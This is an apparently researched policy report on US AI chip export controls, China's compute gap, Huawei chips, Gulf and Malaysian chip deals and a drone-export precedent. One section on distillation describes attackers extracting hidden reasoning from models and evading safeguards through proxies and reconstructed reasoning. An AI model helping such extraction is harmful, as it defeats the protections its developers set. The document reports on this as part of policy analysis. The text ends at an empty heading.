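Chinese labs have since relied on a handful of methods that save compute. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its "experts" for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of one that uses them all. The chips running it must still hold all the parameters in memory, which is what Chinese chipmakers are shortest of. American labs can use the method just as easily, since Google researchers published its modern form in 2017.

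Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. In standard attention, a model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones would take at most 200 million, or 25 times fewer, but would save almost nothing on a short question.

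DeepSeek has its own version of this method. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that other Chinese labs, such as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had adopted it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, mixes standard attention with a kind whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The labs publish these designs, so American companies can copy them too.

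Labs can also use numbers with fewer bits. A model stored in 4-bit numbers takes a quarter of the memory it would take in 16-bit numbers, and a suitable chip can do up to four times as many steps a second. Using fewer bits also adds rounding error, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that some research has found this makes models worse at very low precision. Alibaba has pushed 4-bit formats hard for its Qwen models, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run in a 4-bit format.

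American labs also use low precision, and they have better chips for it, since Blackwell, unlike Hopper, can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Low precision has probably widened the gap in compute so far, although Huawei has added 4-bit support to the Ascend 950, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

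Distillation is different because the lab that is behind gains most from it. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that distils one of the resulting models trains its own model to imitate that model's answers and, if possible, its reasoning. It gets much of the benefit without repeating the trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

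American labs also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, a use CNAS (2026) lists as legitimate. But the lab with the best model has no better model to distil.

The other methods spread in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain why Chinese labs do so well with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that latecomers benefit from ideas that others have shown to work. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Epoch doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

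### How far behind the models are

Most estimates of the gap count the months since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Institute for Progress (IFP) used the same index for its estimate of 6.5 months in October 2026.

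The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had compared its model to much newer American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

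Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from the evaluation group METR to compare open and closed models by the length of task they could complete. Tom's Hardware reported the result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, best US and Chinese models | March 2026 | 1,503 against 1,464 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | 8 months behind |
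| UK AI Security Institute, Chinese open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Mozilla, open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, IFP's estimate | October 2026 | 6.5 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis index, best US and Chinese models | November 2026 | 65 against 47 |

The Arena scores come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and The Next Web (2026) summarises the gap between them as 2.7%. Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into chess-style ratings. With a 39-point lead, users would choose the American model about 56 times in 100.

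The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% with the same votes. Users also can't easily judge a hard proof or a long piece of software, so two models with similar ratings may differ a lot on difficult work. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with the best American models in mathematics but well behind in abstract reasoning, software development and cybersecurity.

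The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also depends on the choice of tests. In Mozilla's data, which ended on 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its test set in the meantime, and Ahmed notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. American models had also improved. Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 had scored 53 on a revised version of the index. If the tests stayed the same after that, Anthropic alone raised the leading score by 12 points within weeks, and a comparison made just after a big American release will look especially bad for China.

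DeepSeek V3.2's lag behind the leading US models on the Epoch index can be measured in two ways. V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, eight months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that score. OpenAI's best model in December scored 7.4 points higher than V3.2. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score had been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap equals 6.4 months of progress.

All these figures may understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to the estimated lead to account for this.

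### What a 16-fold advantage should be worth

IFP estimates how far behind Chinese models would be if compute were the only difference. It assumes that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

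Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. That is two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Subtracting those 6.5 months leaves a lead of 6.5 months, the same as the measured gap.

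That match is a little too neat because it leaves no room for anything else that might help Chinese labs, such as buying training data a few months later at a much lower price, theft of model weights, or ideas that spread by word of mouth. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks these also help and that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. The estimate is also sensitive to the ratio. With Rhodium's ratio of 6, the predicted lead would be 8.4 months, and distillation would need to recover only about two of them. IFP's ratio seems better here because it compares the labs that train the models, not whole countries.

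*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a rough check on the 13-month figure. It estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute would catch up with any given model after eight to 12 months. Distillation may explain some of that fall, so catching up without it could take longer.

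The 13 months also can't all be due to export controls, because American companies would have more chips anyway. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, Goldman Sachs projected that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. If compute were proportional to that spending, the ratio would be 7.5 and the formula would give a lead of 9.4 months, leaving 3.6 months due to controls. This split is crude, since these companies also spend on things other than AI, and Chinese firms would probably spend more if they could buy better chips. But it suggests that the controls' effect on model quality is a matter of months, and that Chinese labs would still have much less compute than American ones if the controls were removed completely.

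The formula also implies that the November 2026 rule on renting would have a modest effect. Ending all rentals would remove about a third of the compute that IFP expects Chinese firms to have at the end of 2027, which the formula converts to a little under two months. The loss would be greater if rented chips did a larger share of training than of other work, as ChinaTalk estimates.

### Distillation and the steps against it

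Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Coding suits distillation because a developer's own computer carries out most of the model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, so the actions stay visible even when the model's reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can also run the code to check that it works.

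Beijing rejects the accusations. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot attributes the improvements in its Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design. American companies also learn from rivals' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

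People who work on these models disagree about how much distillation contributes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed an earlier set of Anthropic's accusations and judged the effect of the reported campaigns "very mixed". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs use distilled data mostly to give a model a start, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. This conflicts with IFP's estimate less than it seems to, because a good starting point saves a lab a lot of reinforcement learning, and most of the estimate is about time saved.

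American labs have moved to stop distillers from collecting their models' outputs to train other models. Many distillers want a model's hidden reasoning, which it produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It now charges for requests that its models refuse as suspected distillation, and the new measures may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

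Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around technical measures against distillation. Grey-market resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models learn a lot from these reconstructions. In *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), RAND doubts that technical measures alone will deter distillation.

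ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House and thought that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead. The newsletter also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that a shortage of chips and good data had led some labs to distil Claude instead of building their own systems. If so, Chinese labs partly made up for the American chips they were denied by using the output of American models.

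### Serving users

Compute affects the number of users a lab can serve much more directly than it affects the quality of its best model. By IFP's formula, a lab that loses half its chips falls 3.25 months further behind. The same loss halves the number of users it can serve, unless it runs the model more efficiently.

Early on, Chinese firms ran short of computing power to run their models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the model immediately topped the rankings for open-weight models, but within days the company apologised for how slow it was. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Mint argues that this shortage helps explain why Chinese labs publish their weights. Companies with plenty of Nvidia chips, such as the American firm Hugging Face, can then run the models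 for customers the labs can't serve.

Chinese models trained with less computing power serve users well but earn their labs little. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that developers used most through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. Low prices and free downloads explain part of this gap, so it isn't due to the chip shortage alone.

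Chinese AI companies were still short of computing power at the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects its shortage could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and will be first in line for Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are worse placed because they lose money and need new models to attract investors.

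### Two readings of a small gap

Critics conclude from the small gap that the controls failed. They say that scarcity pushed Chinese labs to become efficient, that those labs publish models ranking close to the best in the world, and that American companies lost sales for little in return. Anthropic disagrees, calling the controls "incredibly successful" and saying that Chinese labs have come close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with those labs and wants tighter controls, and Nvidia has an interest in the critics' conclusion.

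Some facts favour Anthropic's reading. There are signs that six leading Chinese models were trained on Blackwell chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. If the best Chinese models depended on banned chips, they are poor evidence of what China could do without those chips. But a control that its targets could evade for years failed in practice, whatever it might have done with better enforcement. Critics are also right that Chinese labs are good at research, since distillation does not produce a sparse attention design.

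RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a third explanation, that controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. The arithmetic above supports this. Model quality depends on the number of doublings of compute, so losing a large share of its chips sets a lab back only a few months, while the number of users it can serve falls in proportion to the loss. We would therefore expect a roughly similar small gap between models even if the controls took away a lot of compute.

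If the gap is small because Chinese labs are efficient, it should stay small now that the United States has restricted chip rental and American labs have made distillation harder. If it is small because of rented chips and distillation, it should grow towards IFP's 13 months. Chan expects the effects of the curbs on distillation to appear first, in minor updates, because labs use distilled data in post-training, the later stage that refines a model. The effects of losing rented chips should appear in the next flagship models, whose basic training needs the most compute.

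The first reports of delays have appeared. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would slow training of its Hunyuan models. Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Companies may blame American rules for delays they would have had anyway, so these reports are weaker evidence than the models themselves will be.

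### DeepSeek V5 on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The story comes from STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the plan a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Until now DeepSeek has used Ascend chips mostly for inference, and it returned to Nvidia's chips after an earlier attempt to train on them.

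It has been preparing for a second try. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. In September DeepSeek and Huawei presented joint programming software and a system of 128 Ascend 950s tuned for it. The software also runs on Nvidia and AMD chips (Expansión, 2026, *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia*), so developers could switch suppliers while rewriting less code.

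Huawei's hardware is probably fast enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. An Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H800, so V3's final run would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD of 8,192 chips could finish that in about four weeks if it matched the utilization of DeepSeek's H800s. V5 will almost certainly need much more computing power, and it is doubtful whether thousands of Ascends can work together for weeks without breaking down.

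If DeepSeek does all of V5's basic training on Ascends and the model is no further behind than V4 Pro was, it will have changed supplier without a visible loss of quality. A delay, a switch back to Nvidia partway through, or early experiments on rented Nvidia chips would weaken that conclusion, though outsiders might never learn of the experiments. Success would also be easier for DeepSeek than for the rest of the industry, because Huawei has good reason to give such a customer its best chips and engineers but makes too few training chips to treat everyone that way.

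## Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and armed drones before them

American chip controls also affect countries that Washington is not trying to hold back. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia want Nvidia's chips for their data centres, and American officials mainly worry that Chinese firms will end up with the chips or rent time on them. Washington has therefore mostly offered these countries chips on conditions rather than refusing them outright. Critics warn that buyers who dislike the conditions will go to Huawei. Armed drones are a precedent. In the 2010s the United States refused to sell them to several Middle Eastern governments, which bought Chinese drones instead.

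### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to ration AI chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, could buy chips with almost no restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under tight controls. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed a middle group that included the Gulf states, Malaysia and some European Union members, such as Poland.

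A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 1,700 advanced chips, a year without a licence. A company could apply for a special status and, if it satisfied BIS that it was secure, buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips for one country by the end of 2027. BIS set that limit one generation behind the computing power it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Other buyers had to apply for ordinary licences.

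The rule was less strict for cloud companies from the United States and its allies. A company approved by BIS could build data centres in the middle group without a licence for each shipment, as long as it kept no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries and less than 7% in any one country outside them. A middle-group country could therefore host more chips if it let an American company own them.

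Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule's rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule's caps never limited any purchases, so there is no way to observe whether they would have driven buyers to Huawei.

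Some countries still needed licences after the caps were withdrawn. In July 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with Chinese parents, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Gulf states needed licences throughout, while Malaysia needed none until November 2026.

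### Huawei's sales abroad

Chatham House argues that American chip policy changes so often that middle powers should be careful about relying on AI technology they do not control. It recommends that they spread their purchases among like-minded states, which would not necessarily help Huawei. The Trump administration is more directly worried about Huawei and has been promoting American hardware so that China does not dominate AI data centres as it did telecommunications, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*.

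Huawei has been looking for foreign customers, but there is little evidence of sales.

| Place | Date | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | June 2026 | Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | The government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a state AI project |
| Egypt | September 2026 | Huawei was competing to build a government data centre, and Washington was preparing a rival bid |
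| Unnamed countries | September 2026 | Huawei was supplying limited volumes |

Huawei's regional cloud chief described the Latin American plan in an interview with Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. Malaysia's project has a budget of 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) and is meant to give the country more control over its own data. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. If the project went ahead, Malaysia's government would be the first outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. No foreign government had therefore publicly done so by September 2026, sixteen months after the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal and almost four years after the first controls.

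The main reason is probably that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not satisfy demand even in China and so had no plan for a full international expansion. He said Huawei supplied "some countries where demand is particularly strong" but did not name them. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a shortage, since doing so would send potential customers elsewhere. The article adds that Huawei's large systems use so much power that they would struggle to compete wherever buyers can get Nvidia's or AMD's.

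American pressure is a second explanation. The administration warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. A government with ties to American banks, cloud providers and the US military might avoid the chip even if Huawei had plenty to sell.

The size of the order matters a great deal. If Malaysia spent its whole budget at the roughly $37,000 Huawei charges for its newer 950DT, it would get about 13,000 chips, less than 1% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could easily spare that many for a sale with so much publicity value. Large Gulf orders are another matter. In November 2025 Washington allowed one Emirati company and one Saudi company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Using the TPP scores of 54,000 for a Blackwell B300 and 12,000 for an Ascend 910C, one company's replacement order would be:

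35,000 × 54,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 158,000 Ascend 910Cs

The two together would need about 315,000, or nearly three-quarters of the 910Cs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Who supplies government AI projects

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* is the best broad evidence on third countries' choices. It indexes 184 government-backed AI projects, with data to June 2026. About 59% of them, or roughly 109, are infrastructure projects, which include data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers access to computing power. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of these, or about 49.

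The other 55% includes many projects that have not disclosed their chips or have not chosen them yet, such as a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research and a new computing centre at the University of Cape Town. Besides Nvidia, CNAS names three chip designers, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, all American. It lists only companies that appear in at least two projects, so Huawei could have one project and not be listed.

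The index also gives a €25 million French upgrade with 112 AMD chips the same weight as a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Blackwells. Counting chips instead might well give Nvidia more than 45%. The index leaves out private data centres, which hold most of the chips in Malaysia.

CNAS reports that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in its latest update, but a project with only domestic partners can still depend on Nvidia. CNAS lists only Korean partners for one large South Korean model, yet SK Telecom, which led the work, trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. CNAS concludes that governments that build national data centres to escape American cloud companies are only moving their dependence from one kind of American technology to another. It finds it hard to imagine a government computing project outside China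 that avoids American technology entirely in the near term.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The UAE began lobbying for chips in the last two years of the Biden administration. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The November 2025 licences went to G42, the UAE's main AI company, and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify the requirements. The Middle East Institute's paper *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing them.

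The UAE signed an assurance agreement with Washington and built what it calls a "regulated technology environment", according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud business, Core42, said the system includes physical measures to stop anyone diverting chips and digital controls on who can use the chips. The American government and Microsoft, a shareholder in G42, influenced its design. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first Nvidia chips had arrived and said his country was "not hedging" with other suppliers.

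The chips arrived a year after the framework agreement, and that delay was the clearest loss of capability in the UAE's case. The licences also covered less computing power than the caps in the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed. G42's 35,000 Blackwells have the processing performance of about 118,000 H100s, a little over a third of the 320,000 that the rule would have let an approved company buy for one country by the end of 2027. G42 might not have won that approval, however.

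In July 2026 BIS went much further and allowed UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies operating in the country to receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one, and BIS kept its separate restrictions on end users, so G42 cannot simply pass the chips on to a Chinese firm. Shortly before, the UAE had joined the American war against Iran with dozens of airstrikes. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, quotes an American official who said joining the war had shown the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally.

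The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In January 2025 a group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national-security adviser who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. It is hard to say how much of its access the UAE gained through data-centre security and how much through airstrikes and money.

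G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control lawyers had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 could register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares to Americans, or put its sensitive businesses under a separate board. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan a company mostly owned by American investors. But G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal control over their data. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored, so becoming American could damage one of G42's main products.

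The UAE also has some bargaining power. It invests in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both of which want G42 to keep getting chips.

Saudi Arabia has spread its orders among American suppliers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that the Saudi company Humain runs Nvidia's B300s and AMD's MI355X and is working with Qualcomm. Having several suppliers protects Humain from a shortage or price rise at any one of them, but not from Washington, which licenses exports by all three. Much of the new capacity isn't for Saudi users. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in an October expansion are for an unnamed American customer.

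### What Malaysia accepted

Malaysia accepted fewer conditions at first because it didn't need American licences. Its government requires no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, it has required one to send high-performance American chips out of the country. It does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. The main limit on Chinese tenants came from Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to no more than 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If so, most operators probably lost little business because of Nvidia's limit.

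That changed in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for Malaysia and exempted American companies. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop sending AI servers there. Malaysian officials say investment remains on track because the big American cloud companies are exempt. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, also expect demand to hold up and shift towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

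Malaysia may therefore lose little computing power overall, while local operators lose a lot. The Diffusion Rule similarly made hosting an American company the easiest way for a middle-group country to get chips.

### Why a scarce good lets its seller set conditions

A buyer will accept conditions as long as the deal is still better than its best alternative. The most that the conditions can cost before the buyer walks away is:

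(value of American chips − their price) − (value of the substitute − its price)

Suppose a company expects $3 billion of value from American chips that cost $2 billion, a gain of $1 billion. Huawei can deliver only a fifth as much compute, worth $600 million, for $500 million, a gain of $100 million. The company will accept audits, reports and limits on tenants that cost it up to $900 million, the difference between the two gains. If Huawei could deliver all the compute for $2.5 billion, the company would gain $500 million from buying Huawei's chips, and would accept only up to $500 million worth of conditions on the American ones. If Huawei matched the American offer in every respect, including price, the company would accept no costly conditions.

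The seller's power therefore shrinks gradually as the substitute improves, and it can shrink a lot while the American chip is still better. A shortage adds to that power, because when customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, Nvidia can turn one away and sell to another without losing a sale.

Washington also has much less power over chips after delivery. It can threaten to withhold spare parts or new models, but that matters only to a buyer who wants more. The G42 deadline works because a five-gigawatt campus will need far more chips than G42 has received, so the company has to care whether BIS renews its status.

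A seller can have little bargaining power when an order is small, as with Malaysia's state cloud. On 18 November 2026, two months after Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei, Washington offered $50 million to take part in the project, about a tenth of its budget. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia will decide the design and procurement, and that Malaysian law will govern the data. The timing suggests that Huawei's interest helped Malaysia get the offer, though neither government has said so. In the Gulf, by contrast, the United States had been charging for access.

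### Armed drones in the 2010s

American restrictions on armed drones came largely from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments that took effect in 1987. It limits exports of missiles, large drones and other systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. The regime does not bind China (DroneXL, 2020).

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Between 2011 and 2019, 18 more countries got them. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to only one country in those years. In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), a statistical study of the years 1994 to 2019, the same researchers found that a country's type of government, as well as security threats such as terrorism,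 influenced whether it sought the weapons.

The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) quotes Justin Bronk, a British airpower researcher, as saying that countries wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China". This is slightly overstated, since seven of the 18 did not buy from China. Israel also sold drones, and Turkey supplied the ones that helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020.

Buyers seem to have regarded Chinese drones as good enough, cheap and free of conditions. The Cipher Brief lists Pakistan, Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among China's customers and says the drones were popular with countries that wanted low prices and unrestricted delivery. *China's Drone Diplomacy*, an academic study, calls China a "supplier of last resort", which suggests that many customers would have preferred to buy elsewhere. But the drones they bought were useful in war. Iraq used armed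 drones against Islamic State, Nigeria used them against Boko Haram, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE used them in deadly strikes in Yemen and Libya. The United States had sold few armed drones, so most of these were very probably Chinese.

The refusals thus changed who supplied the buyers but did little to reduce what they could do. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concluded that American restrictions had not significantly slowed the spread of drones, and that the United States had given up chances to strengthen its partners and influence how they used the weapons. By 2017 more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017). Serbia and Pakistan also said they would use Chinese purchases to start their own drone programmes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

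In the same article, Horowitz says that armed drones were bound to spread "because of Chinese exports", which implies that American restraint might have worked if China had also held back.

Washington issued a new export policy for military drones in February 2015 and a joint declaration with other governments on the export and use of armed drones in October 2016. Limits on American support for the UAE's drone programmes lasted until July 2026, by which time the country had been flying armed drones for years. The rule that gave G42 its chips also ended those limits, according to *BIS Eases Controls on Exports to UAE*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

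### Where the comparison breaks down

The drone case resembles the chip case in some important ways. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were refused armed drones and are major customers for AI chips, and China offers a rival to both products with fewer conditions. But China could make drones in the numbers its customers wanted. It delivered 220 of them to 16 countries over a decade, or about 14 per country, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That many drones can change what an air force can do, but 14 AI chips would hardly matter to a country, and the Gulf companies want tens of thousands.

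China could also export drones without leaving its own forces short, whereas every Ascend chip that Huawei sends abroad is one fewer for Chinese labs. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

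The United States also treats chips differently from armed drones. It mostly refused to sell the drones, so a buyer lost nothing by going to China. It does sell chips to the Gulf, with conditions, and a government that chose Huawei could lose access to Nvidia's next generation. Conditions give a buyer less reason to leave than a refusal does, although harsher conditions would narrow the difference. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policy for assuming that governments will readily trade sovereignty for technology. The clause requiring G42 to become American is a severe test of that assumption.

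The comparison with drones would fit much better if Huawei could meet Chinese demand and had chips left over. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes at least thirteen times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026. G42's deadline in April 2027 falls well before then, so Washington can probably insist on tough terms for that renewal, though it might not be able to for one in the 2030s.

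## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A company that owns no AI chips can still use AI by paying for a model that runs on the provider's servers. American export controls first reached these customers on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

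### How the order came and went

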